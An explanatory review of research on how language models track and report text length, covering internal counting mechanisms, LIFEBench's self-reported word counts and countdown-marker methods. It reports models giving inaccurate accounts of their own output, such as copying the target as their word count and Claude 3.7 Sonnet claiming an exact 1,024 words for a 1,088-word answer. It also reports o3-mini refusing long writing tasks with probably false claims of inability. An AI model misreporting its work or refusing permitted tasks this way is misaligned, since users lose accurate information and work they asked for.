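They then changed Haiku's count without changing the text. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for a different count. Making this change in only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Replacing the estimate of the characters remaining also shifted the prediction. These tests are much stronger evidence than the probes, because they show that Haiku's behavior depends on the count.

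Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the count by inserting the characters `@@` into the aluminum prompt while keeping the line length the same. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also respond to `@@`. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, `@@` marks a place from which it can make sense to start counting a line. With `@@` in the prompt, the heads split their attention between the marker and the previous line break, and Haiku no longer predicted the next one correctly.

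They tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and the break usually remained the top prediction. A few, mostly code symbols such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`, disrupted the prediction badly. Sequences that drew more attention away from the line break tended to be more disruptive. The counter's accuracy therefore depends on the text's content as well as its length.

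### What other models do

The original study covers one closed model. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats parts of it in five families of open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the share of line breaks each model predicted, how well a probe recovered the count (R², where 1 is perfect), and the layer where the probe worked best.

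| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (whole family) | 0.363 | 6 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (whole family) | 0.491 | 18 |

Pythia-410m predicted more than three times as many line breaks as GPT-2 XL, a larger model, so size doesn't explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more, particularly how much wrapped text it contains. Gemma 3 predicts breaks well even though a simple probe reads its count poorly. It may store the count in a form that such a probe misses.

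Unlike Anthropic, T-Tech never found the count clearest in the first two layers. In most of its models, three dimensions captured nearly all the variation, while Haiku needed six. These differences may come partly from the experiments, because T-Tech used only one line width and Anthropic used many. In the stronger models, the curve made about one full turn over the 150 characters T-Tech chose to analyze, so it is unclear how much of its shape comes from the model and how much from that choice of range.

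In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found a curve in three dimensions in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Erasing those dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while erasing three random ones had little effect. So the model does use the count, but not very well. Its breaks missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when it had seen only one to three earlier lines.

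The researchers then tried to improve the counter. Ordinary training on line breaks cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, though it barely changed the curve. In a second version, they trained the model only to bring its internal curve closer to an ideal helix, without telling it where the breaks belonged, and the error fell to 7.3. But copying the cleaner curve from either trained model into the original one reduced the error only to 12.9, so a cleaner internal count did little good by itself, even for line breaking. The training must have changed something besides the curve, perhaps how later layers use the count.

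The mechanism extends beyond line breaks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length that ended in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, almost all the sentences had exactly the right length. For a target of 24 words, the median error was still under four words.

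Three heads in one layer read the target length from the request, and their combined output rises as the sentence nears its end. When Dunefsky and colleagues copied the activations for a shorter target into the request for a longer one, the final word became much more likely at the shorter length. The same heads were active near the ends of repeated strings, tweets quoted in news articles and cells in text tables. The researchers found the same alignment of curves as in Haiku. Gurnee and Ameisen also led the Haiku study, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but it shows that one mechanism can serve many tasks.

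### Estimating how much text is left

All these tasks have a target length, stated or visible in the text. Most answers have no target, but models also carry some information about how long those answers will be. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama, Olmo and Mistral), using seven sets of prompts that ranged from trivia and school mathematics to counting aloud.

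They trained two kinds of probe. One reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, and predicts the answer's total length, T tokens. The other reads the activations at every token of the answer and predicts how many tokens are left, which is T − t after t tokens. Both probes are linear, so they only take a weighted sum of the activations and have little capacity to compute the length themselves. A good prediction therefore suggests that the activations already encode the length in a simple form.

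For Llama's answers to school mathematics problems, which averaged about 230 tokens, the errors before the answer began were:

| Prediction | Mean absolute error, in tokens |
|---|---|
| The same typical length every time | 58.7 |
| From the prompt's length and vocabulary | 50.5 |
| From the model's activations (probe) | 42.3 |

Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the software draws tokens at random and the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. When the researchers drew ten answers to each problem, the length of a typical answer differed from the median of the others by 34.8 tokens. Taking that as the minimum error, the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over a constant guess, and the prompt's surface features achieved 34%. The activations evidently contain more information about the coming length than the wording of the question does, but the estimate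 is still imprecise. Across all the natural-language tasks, the probe's error at this stage was 57% to 88% of the error from a constant guess.

The researchers also tested whether the probe that reads every token tracks the model's progress through an answer. They trained copies of it on shuffled targets, which let the copies learn typical lengths but not progress. In one run the copies were off by about 67 tokens and the real probe by 34.5, so the real probe was tracking position within the answer. It wasn't always more accurate than counting down from the first prediction. For Llama, it did better than the countdown on school mathematics and slightly worse on harder multiple-choice questions.

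The estimate is also partly specific to its task. A probe trained on Llama's counting-aloud answers did worse than a constant guess on every natural-language task, and one trained on school mathematics barely beat a constant guess on the multiple-choice questions. Probes trained on more varied text transferred better to other tasks.

Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they go back on a step. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length jumped by 73 tokens on average at this word, while at comparable places elsewhere it fell by about one. It looks as if the model revises its estimate when it finds a mistake, though Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe may simply have learned that a lot of text tends to follow "Wait". In their example, the prediction rose from 71 to 277 tokens when 802 were still to come.

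Shifting Llama's activations along the probe's direction changed the average length of its answers, which ranged from 155 tokens at one end of the usable range to 283 at the other. The researchers did not try random directions for comparison, and they do not establish whether the model uses this estimate when its activations are not altered.

### From an internal estimate to a stated number

Haiku's internal count is not enough to tell a user how long its text is, because it measures only the characters since the last line break. A 200-word paragraph has perhaps 1,200 characters, eight times the longest line in the study. If the paragraph were wrapped at 50 characters, the model would have to add up 24 separate line counts, and nothing in the study shows it doing so. Even if it could, errors of five characters a line would add up to about 24 characters (four words) if they were independent,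 or 120 characters (20 words) if they all went in the same direction.

The estimate of remaining length is even less useful for a finished text. When the last token is written, the number remaining is zero whether the answer had 50 words or 500. Before the answer begins, the same information could in principle support a forecast of its length. Merzouk and colleagues cite work from 2023 that asked models for such forecasts and used them to schedule requests. They did not compare the forecasts a model states with the estimates a probe extracts from its activations.

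A model may also represent the right count internally but fail to output it, as Datta and colleagues concluded for letter counts. The Llama model that wrote 10-word sentences could convert a number into an internal length, since it took its target from the numeral in the request. To report its own count, a model must convert an internal length into a number, which Dunefsky and colleagues did not test.

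Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question asking which of two lines was shorter, then inserted `@@` into one of them. The insertion changed Haiku's answer, regardless of the order of the choices. But when the text after the `@@` was longer than the other line, Haiku chose the other line as shorter, as expected if the marker restarted the count and Haiku used the restarted count to answer. This suggests that a model's explicit judgements of length can rely on the same mechanism as its line breaks, and share that mechanism's errors.

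Choosing the shorter of two lines is still much easier than giving a number, and the `@@` might have influenced the answer in some other way. A more direct test would replace the internal count, as the researchers did in the aluminum prompt, and then ask the model how many characters the line has. If its answer changed to match the replacement, the model would be reporting its internal count. None of these studies included that test, so they don't show whether a wrong word count comes from a poor internal estimate or from a failure to report a good one.

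## Asking models how many words they wrote

A model's internal estimate of length is useful to a user only if the model can turn it into a number, and the simplest test is to ask for one. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark of how well models write to a requested length, included an experiment in which 26 models ended their answers with a count of the words they had just written. Many of the reported counts seemed to depend on the requested length, so interpreting them requires knowing how far the texts' actual lengths were from the request.

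### How LIFEBench measures length

LIFEBench builds 10,800 prompts from 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The tasks are 120 open-ended questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long texts to summarize. Each task appears with every combination of ten target lengths, which double from 16 words to 8,192, and three kinds of constraint ("equal to", "at most" and "at least").

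A program counts English answers in words and Chinese answers in characters. It treats each unbroken run of letters, digits and apostrophes as a word. The sentence about the well-known trail has nine words under this rule, compared with seven, eight or ten under the earlier ones.

The score depends on the relative deviation, LD:

LD = (actual length − target length) / target length

For an "equal to" target, a text that is too short scores 100 · exp(5 · LD), and a text that is too long scores 100 · exp(−2 · LD). If the target is 500 words, a 400-word text has an LD of −0.2 and scores 100 · exp(−1), or about 37. A 600-word text has an LD of 0.2 and scores 100 · exp(−0.4), or about 67. Short texts lose more points because a user can delete extra words more easily than supply missing ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues set the constants 5 and 2 empirically, and other values could change the ranking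 of the models.

The score also limits the effect of a few extreme misses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning missed its targets by 33% on average, partly because some answers to 16-word requests were far too long. It still scored 61.3, higher than Qwen3-32B, which scored 57.6 and missed by 19% on average. For "at most" and "at least" targets, every text that complies scores 100.

### How far the texts missed their targets

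These results are for models from early 2025. On "equal to" targets, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60, the score for a text about 10% too short or 26% too long. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 75.4. Models did much better on looser targets. Nineteen scored above 90 on "at most" targets, which even a very short answer satisfies, and six scored above 90 on "at least" targets.

| Model, "equal to" targets | 16 words | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average of all ten |
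|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 52.6 | 35.6 | 58.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 35.2 |

GPT-4o's scores collapse because its answers stayed at around 1,000 words even when the target was much higher. The published deviations imply that its English answers averaged about 950 words for a target of 1,024, 1,110 for 2,048, 1,020 for 4,096 and 980 for 8,192.

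o3-mini's score dropped at 8,192 words for a different reason. Nearly half of its answers at that length were refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." These refusals are also claims by the model about its own output, and many were probably false, since o3-mini fell short by only 12% on average when the constraint was "at least 8,192 words".

Planning helped a good deal. When the researchers gave four other models a hand-written outline for creative pieces of 8,192 words, the models scored between 66.6 and 76.4. Without an outline, the same models had scored between 1.7 and 12.3 across all tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair because the higher scores cover only creative writing, but that can hardly explain a gain of more than 57 points. The models could produce long texts but lacked a way to spread the content over the length.

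### The counts the models reported

For the self-report experiment, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used 60 of the tasks, again half in each language, with seven target lengths from 128 to 8,192 words. They told the models to end each answer with its word count, meaning "the actual number of words generated, rather than the instructed target". A program then compared the stated count with the real one.

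Most models wrote too much when the target word count was low and too little when it was high. Their self-reported counts missed the target in the same directions but by less, so models usually underreported the length of texts that ran over and overreported the length of texts that fell short. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models anchor their estimates on the requested number.

The clearest example was GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model. Despite instructions not to, it reported the requested word count even when its text was a different length. In the main test, its English answers averaged about 940 words for a target of 1,024 and about 2,130 for a target of 8,192. Repeating the target would overstate the first length by 9% and the second almost fourfold.

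Two other models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, consistently reported fewer words than they had written. They were not simply repeating the target, because their texts often fell short of it at 8,192 words, and repeating it would then have given counts that were too high.

The most accurate reports came from o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without reasoning. These models also did well at writing to length, and the researchers suggest that being able to estimate a text's length helps a model control it. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it less than it appears to. If a model just gives the target as its word count, the error in that count equals the amount by which the text missed the target. Its reports would therefore become more accurate as its writing got closer to the target, even if it never estimated the length.

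Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also raise the possibility that the wrong counts are a form of deception. Their experiment can't settle that, since it records only the number, not how the model arrived at it. A simpler explanation is that when a piece of writing in the training data ends with a word count, the count usually matches the length someone asked for, so a model is likely to give the requested number whatever the text's real length.

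### Telling a copied number from a bad estimate

A model's reported word count is a measurement only if it depends on the length of the text. If a model asked for 200 words always reports 200, whether it wrote 150 or 250, the user can't use the report to check whether the text met the target.

Average error doesn't reveal the difference. Imagine four texts written to a 200-word target. One model copies the target, and another makes a poor estimate that is always 20% too low:

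| Actual words (invented) | Copied count | Poor estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200 | 120 |
| 190 | 200 | 152 |
| 210 | 200 | 168 |
| 250 | 200 | 200 |
| Mean absolute error | 30 | 40 |

The copied counts have the smaller error, but the estimates are far more useful. They put the four texts in the right order, and a user who knew about the bias could multiply them by 1.25 to recover every length exactly. No correction could recover the lengths from the copied counts. A single report isn't enough to tell whether a count was copied or estimated, because a poor estimate can happen to equal the target, as it does in the last row.

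To tell whether a model is estimating its word count or copying the target from the request, a researcher can hold the target fixed and compare texts of different lengths. Copied counts will stay the same, while even bad estimates should rise with the length of the text. The researcher can also hold the text fixed and vary the target. If the same 300-word text follows a request for 200 words in one conversation and for 400 in another, a copied count will double, while an estimate should hardly change.

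In LIFEBench's experiment, the target word count and the text's actual length change together, because a higher target usually leads to a longer text. If a model just repeats the target as its count, its reported counts will still rise with actual length, which can look like evidence that it measured the text. A more informative test compares reported counts with actual lengths among answers to the same target, since those answers still vary in length.

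The comparison would also clarify what "anchoring" means. Suppose the target is 1,000 words, the texts have 700, and the reports average 850. Every report could be a compromise between an estimate and the target, or half the reports could be 1,000 and the other half 700. All the counts are distorted in the first case, whereas half are right in the second, though the user can't tell which. The individual reports would show the difference, because copied ones would all equal the target. LIFEBench's targets would help identify copying, since a model that estimates a text's length might well report 4,000 but is unlikely to arrive at 4,096 by chance.

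Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also ran a test in which models could not do well by repeating the target length. They told the models to insert a marker after every 100 words, in texts with targets of 512 words and up. At the shorter targets, most models kept the markers close to 100 words apart, and o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning did so at every length. At longer targets, some models' spacing was far from 100 words, with gaps ranging from 50 to 800 words in the texts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

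This test excludes models that produced fewer than 20 texts with markers, so its results may overstate how well models do overall. It still suggests that many models can judge a stretch of 100 words better than they can state the length of a whole text. A model that spaces its markers evenly could estimate its total fairly well by multiplying the number of markers by 100. Neither experiment asked models to do this, so it is unclear whether they would use their markers or still report the target length.

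### Asking without a target

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, collected 1,000 summaries of US government reports from three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Each summary had a random target length between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked how many tokens it contained. The new prompt contained only the summary and the question, so the model could not copy the target.

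All three models estimated the length of short texts fairly accurately but made larger errors on longer texts. The same happened when the researchers repeated the study with words and with sentences. This supports the view that models estimate length poorly even without a target length to influence them.

However, part of the increase in mean absolute error would occur even if a model's relative accuracy were the same at every length. A model that is always 10% off is off by 10 tokens on a 100-token text and by 40 tokens on a 400-token text. The increase shows that a model is worse at judging longer texts only if the error grows faster than the text length.

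The prompt also did not tell the model that it had written the text. This only partly limits what the study shows about self-reports, because a model that reads its summary in a new conversation gets the same tokens it produced before and still has to work out their number from them. It does lose the rest of the conversation, including the target and any plan it made. Merzouk and colleagues found that models have a rough estimate of an answer's length before they begin to write it, and the model may lose that estimate too. The results therefore measure how well a model can estimate the length of text in front of it. When a user asks right after the answer, the model could also draw on the earlier conversation and its initial estimate.

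Xiao and colleagues compared these estimates with how closely each model had kept to its length targets. Between the two Qwen models, the better estimator usually also controlled length better. Llama estimated words much more accurately than tokens, and it also controlled words better. The table shows the size of that difference in the paper's main experiments, giving the average miss when the models wrote summaries with targets of 100 to 400 tokens or words and of 5 to 30 sentences.

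| Model | Average miss, in tokens | Average miss, in words | Exactly the right number of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.2 | 70.7 | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 60.6 | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 108.7 | 32.8 | 46.6% |

Llama's results are more persuasive because they compare the same model across different units. Its general ability to follow instructions should not make its errors depend so much on the unit. People usually ask for lengths in words, so Llama has probably had more practice estimating word counts and writing to them.

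The link is weak, and it rests on only three models. When the same models wrote short biographies to a word target, Qwen3-4B missed by 27.7 words on average and Qwen3-8B by 55.1, which reverses their order on the summaries. The ability to estimate length presumably doesn't change much between kinds of text, so something else must also affect control. Xiao and colleagues found stronger evidence that better counts improve control when they gave models exact figures from an external counter.

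### Claude counting in its reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers has another option. It can write a draft, count the words and revise. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues looked at how Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this, because its reasoning was visible and o3-mini's was not. They give three transcripts, in which the model expands a short story about a trip to the beach to 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words. (For two of the three, the paper prints a prompt that does not match the reasoning below it.)

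For the 16-word version, Claude numbered every word of each draft. It counted 16 words in one draft because it had numbered the full stop, then corrected the total to 15. It replaced a word, counted 15 again, and rewrote the sentence. The final version has 16 words, after 466 words of reasoning.

At 1,024 words the model changed its method. It went through the draft sentence by sentence and put a total after each one, without numbering the words. The paper reproduces the first twelve of these totals together with the sentences, so anyone can check them. Under LIFEBench's counting rule they come out as follows:

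| Actual length of the sentences | Claude's totals |
|---|---|
| 5, 6, 9 and 11 words | One too high each time |
| 9, 13, 14 and 15 words | All correct |
| 20, 21, 21 and 23 words | 19 each time |

Only four of the twelve totals are right. The errors are too regular to be slips in counting. The model gave the same total for every sentence of 20 words or more, which suggests that it was estimating and used a stock figure for long sentences. Where the total for a short sentence was one too high, the model may have counted the full stop, as in the first transcript, but this is a guess.

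After some additions, Claude counted "once more to verify", again sentence by sentence. The paper shows nine totals from this second count, and all of them match the first count, including six errors. Repeating a check is useful only if it can give a different result, and here the model may have copied its earlier totals, which were still in its reasoning.

Claude then concluded, "Total word count: 1024 words exactly," but its answer has 1,088. LIFEBench still gives 88 points to an answer that is 6% too long. The errors in the sentence totals explain only part of the difference. The twelve totals add up to 162, while the sentences have 167 words, which makes the totals 3% too low. At that rate, the totals for a text of 1,088 words would have come to about 1,055. The remaining gap could come from worse totals later in the draft, faulty addition, or changes between the draft and the answer.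 The model may also have never added the totals up and written down the number it was aiming for.

The third transcript contains no counting. Claude planned the story in nine parts, from 400 words for the conclusion to 1,200 for the complications, for a total of 8,200. After the draft, it wrote that the text had "approximately 8200 words". The draft's five passages had 8,624 words in total, and the final answer had 8,961. The reported number seems to come from the plan. Removing the target from the prompt would not prevent this kind of copying if the model could still read its plan.

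Three transcripts of one model can show how counting in the reasoning may succeed or fail, but not how often. The careful count of 16 words was probably not typical. Across all the 16-word tasks, Claude scored 58.0 with reasoning and 58.5 without it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow length instructions best, mainly because of o3-mini. But for six of their models there is a closely related version that differs mostly in whether it reasons, and in those pairs the benefit is uneven:

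| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.3 | 47.7 |

A model can use its reasoning to count, but it may instead plan the content or produce totals that are no better than guesses. The method in the first transcript worked because the model numbered each word. Doing this for a longer text would take a lot of reasoning, and the reasoning for the 1,024-word story was already 5,910 words long without numbering each word.

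### Models from 2026

No comparable test of self-reported word counts seems to exist for models released in late 2026. Several recent studies offer indirect evidence by measuring how well newer models keep to a requested length.

The better models now have little trouble keeping short texts to a requested length. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked models to critique images within a narrow range, such as 30 to 60 words. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B complied every time, while three older small models complied in fewer than half their critiques. The models in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) also stayed close to limits of 50 to 200 words. With a limit of 1,000 words, their answers ranged from 28% of that length for Grok 4 to 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The short answers still complied, because 1,000 words was a maximum. The limit did affect length, since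 every model wrote at least 1.4 times as much as it did with no limit.

Long texts remain harder. The 10,272 story prompts in *StoryScope* (2026) asked for "approximately" a given number of words, with a median of 5,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the target by 16.6% on average and GPT-5.4 by 40.2%. Fewer than one in ten of GPT-5.4's stories came within 10% of the target. Its stories were only about 400 words too long on average, so those that were far too long and far too short must have mostly cancelled out.

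*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models on military planning briefs. The prompt stated a limit of 3,000 words, which the researchers enforced before grading. In the main test, sixteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote at least 30 briefs each. Only 285 briefs stayed below the limit, so at least 195 reached it.

Self-reports become harder to interpret as models get better at meeting length targets. A model that writes 50 words when asked for 50 can report the correct count by repeating the target. A new version of LIFEBench's experiment could therefore find much more accurate reports on short texts even if no model had learned to measure their length. Long texts, and texts where the model missed its target, would be more informative.

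The closest recent evidence on measurement concerns input rather than output. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to estimate how many tokens their current prompt contained. Over 50 prompts, GPT-5.4 came closest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. The models had no target to copy, but for longer prompts of different lengths they kept giving the same few precise-looking figures, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reported 19 words for every long sentence.

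## Writing the count into the text

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet got its 16-word story exactly right, it had numbered every word of its drafts in its reasoning. A model can also write the numbers into the answer itself. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) uses a prompt that makes the model put a countdown marker before each word, and a program deletes the markers afterwards.

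### One marker per word

An eight-word sentence looks like this in their format:

`<8>The <7>old <6>bridge <5>finally <4>reopened <3>on <2>Monday <1>morning. <0>`

The prompt tells the model to start at the target length, lower the number by one each time, put one word after each marker and stop after `<0>`. A word can include punctuation but not a space. The method needs no retraining or access to the model's internals, so it also works on closed models.

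After "Monday", a model without markers has to work out that it has written seven words and has one left, whereas a model with markers only has to subtract one from the last marker, `<2>`, and write `<1>`. Counting 200 words becomes 200 subtractions of one, each depending only on the previous marker. The model needs the target only to start the countdown, because every countdown ends at zero.

Xie and Lee chose to count in steps of one after asking eleven models how many "tokens" were in sentences of one to ten words. The models were nearly always right up to two words, but at ten words they were right less than 20% of the time. The test probably understates their ability, because a model might have taken "tokens" to mean the pieces its tokenizer makes rather than words. The open model that Dunefsky and colleagues studied almost always hit targets below 11 words without markers.

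An earlier method, *PositionID* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), counts up instead. It had GPT-4 Turbo write a number after each word, as in "The 1 sun 2 is 3 shining 4 brightly 5." The model's average distance from the target length fell from 8.7 words to 4.8. A model counting up has to compare each number with the target to know when to stop, which a countdown avoids. Neither paper compares the two directions on the same task.

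### Results by task and length

Xie and Lee ran the countdown on four kinds of task. These are the shares of GPT-4.1's answers that had exactly the right length:

| Task | Target length | Plain request | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text in English | 1–1,000 words | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| Free text in Chinese | 1–1,000 characters | 1.8% | 53.7% |
| News summaries | Same as a human summary, about 20 words | 30.4% | 96.0% |
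| News summaries | 50 words | 18.1% | 85.8% |
| News summaries | 120 words | 9.8% | 81.5% |
| Varied questions (MT-Bench-LI) | Same as another model's answer | 9.7% | 74.9% |
| LIFEBench, "equal to" targets | 16–8,192 words or characters | 4.5% | 39.1% |

Some other models gained nearly as much. On free text in English, DeepSeek-V3 went from 0.7% to 86.8% and the small open model Qwen3-8B from 0.6% to 72.1%, though GPT-4.1 mini reached only 38.9%.

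Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. GPT-4.1's score on the varied questions is more than 95% in the abstract but 74.9% in the results table. The score for the plain request on the shortest summaries is 72.3% in a condensed table but 30.4% in the full results. The improvement is large with either set of figures.

On LIFEBench, GPT-4.1 hit the exact word count 89% of the time at 16 words and more than 60% of the time at targets up to 256. Its average over all ten lengths was 39.1%, so it can have averaged at most about 12% on the five targets from 512 words up. Yet its length score stayed above 95 until 2,048 words, so most of its texts must have been very close to the target. The counting rule may explain some of the missed exact matches. The countdown prompt treats "well-known" as one word, while LIFEBench's own counter treats it as two. If Xie and Lee used that counter, a few hyphens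 would spoil an exact match in a long text.

One analysis classifies 87% of the failures on LIFEBench as texts that were one unit short because the model had fused a count marker with its word or character. That can't be right for the benchmark as a whole, because the seven models' length scores average only 71. A text that is one word short loses few points, so the average would be at least 85 if the 87% figure held throughout.

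When Qwen3-8B wrote 50-word summaries, the countdown raised its exact matches from 5.0% to 90.8% but also raised its average miss from 7 words to 111. The failed summaries must therefore have missed by about 1,200 words on average, which suggests that the model sometimes didn't stop. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers. Xie and Lee suspect that it treated the countdown as an attempt to make it reveal its hidden reasoning.

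### Quality and cost

The countdown can make answers worse. When o4-mini judged the answers to the varied questions, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 4.84 to 4.06 and DeepSeek-V3's from 5.73 to 5.03. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and the three Qwen models' scores rose. For the news summaries, Xie and Lee measured how much of the wording matched a human summary. GPT-4.1's score fell only a little, but Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.174 to 0.122 at the shortest length.

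When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft first and then revised it with the countdown in the same response, its score rose to 5.33, higher than with the plain request, and 66.9% of its answers still had the exact length. This suggests that the drop in score comes from composing and counting at the same time.

Xie and Lee did not measure how many tokens the markers add, so the figures here are rough estimates. A marker like `<150>` probably takes three tokens, one for the number and one for each bracket. A 200-word text takes about 260 tokens, and 200 markers would add 600, more than tripling the length. At 8,192 words, most of the numbers have four digits and probably take two tokens each, so the markers alone would take almost 32,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 can write at most 32,768 tokens in one response, which leaves almost no room for the text.

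### MarkerGen

Yuan and colleagues also began with models that write their own markers, but they used them to find out where length errors come from. They measured each part of the task separately:

- **Identifying words.** The model labels a text word by word, and the researchers compare its last number with the true count. They subtract the error it makes when every word is replaced by the letter "A", which leaves only the mistakes in recognising words.
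- **Counting them.** The model labels only every second, fourth or up to every 64th word. Any error beyond the identifying error is a counting error.
- **Planning.** The model assigns a length to each part of its answer, and the researchers compare the sum with the target.
- **Aligning the text.** The model writes to a target with markers, and the researchers compare its last marker with the target. The gap shows how far the model stopped from the target by its own count.

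They then divided the models' actual length error in proportion to these four measurements, attributing 48% to counting, 44% to identifying and 7% to aligning. These shares don't show how much of the error would disappear if one ability became perfect.

The share for identifying also depends heavily on the counting rule. Yuan and colleagues use the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over 3 lazy dogs, running swiftly across the park." It has 14 words by an ordinary count, but 16 under their rule, which treats the comma and the full stop as words. Under that rule, a model that answers 14 is wrong by 12.5%. The identifying errors of their four models ranged from 11.6% to 14.9%, so disagreement about punctuation may account for much of what they measured.

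In Yuan and colleagues' method, MarkerGen, a program, rather than the model, identifies and counts the words during writing. The program pauses the model at chosen points to insert a marker such as `[150 words]`. For a 200-word target, the markers come after words 100, 150, 175, 188, 194, 197, 199 and 200. Each gap is about half the one before, so the model can write freely at first and gets more frequent counts near the end. The team found that frequent markers throughout a text interfered with its content and made models stop early.

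MarkerGen has the model plan the answer, draft it without strict attention to length, and then rewrite it with the markers. Skipping the draft gave more accurate lengths but worse texts. For Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced the length error from 4.5% to 2.7% but lowered the quality score from 4.54 to 4.28 out of 5.

The same model also had to write the markers itself, at several fixed spacings. The table gives its average error as a share of the target length:

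| A marker after every | Model counts | Program counts |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 15.5% | 4.8% |
| 4 words | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| 16 words | 34.6% | 4.9% |

When the model counted, its error doubled if a marker had to cover four words instead of one. This supports Xie and Lee's choice of single steps, which they did not test against larger ones. The 15.5% error for single words is close to the 14.9% this model scored for identifying words, though it looks far worse than Xie and Lee's results. A model that correctly numbers its words, in the ordinary sense of "word", would still miss a target that includes punctuation.

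Across four sets of tasks and five models, MarkerGen cut the average error from about 18% to 5.6% without lowering quality. The comparison was demanding because the competing models could write several versions and keep the one closest to the target. But MarkerGen has to interrupt the model as it writes, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

Xiao and colleagues got worse results when they rebuilt MarkerGen from its description. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of summaries within ten words of the target rose from 14% to 55%, but the average distance from the target did not improve and the quality score fell from 4.81 to 3.54. They attribute the problems to markers that disrupted the prose mid-sentence and to models that didn't follow the instructions at each stage. Their version may differ from the original, but Yuan and colleagues also report a conflict between frequent markers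 and good prose.

### When the written count is correct

A countdown that starts at 200 and ends at 0 doesn't guarantee 200 words. The count is correct if every number from 200 down to 1 appears exactly once and each has exactly one word. Here is a countdown that breaks the rule:

`<8>The <7>old <6>bridge <5>finally <4>reopened <2>on <1>Monday. <0>`

It starts at 8 and ends at 0, but the model skipped 3, so the sentence has only seven words. In general, a countdown from N gives this number of words:

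words = N − skipped numbers − markers without a word + repeated markers + extra words after a marker

A skipped number and an extra word can cancel out. If the model had written "reopened on" after `<4>`, then "Monday" and "morning" after `<2>` and `<1>`, the sentence would have eight words despite the skipped number. Xie and Lee's prompt also warns against finishing with bare markers, as in `<3><2><1><0>`, when the model runs out of things to write.

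Even a perfect sequence gives a correct count only under the model's rule for what counts as one word. For questions that call for code, Xie and Lee changed their rule so that a whole line of code counts as one word. An answer can then meet its target exactly under that rule but miss it when checked with an ordinary word counter.

Removing the markers must also leave the words unchanged. A program that only deletes markers ensures this, but a model that rewrites the text can change the words. *Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025) has models number every word of a draft summary and then write "those SAME" words as a paragraph. This method beat the better of two plain requests for only three of six models. In one of the paper's examples, the finished summary has 99 words instead of 100.

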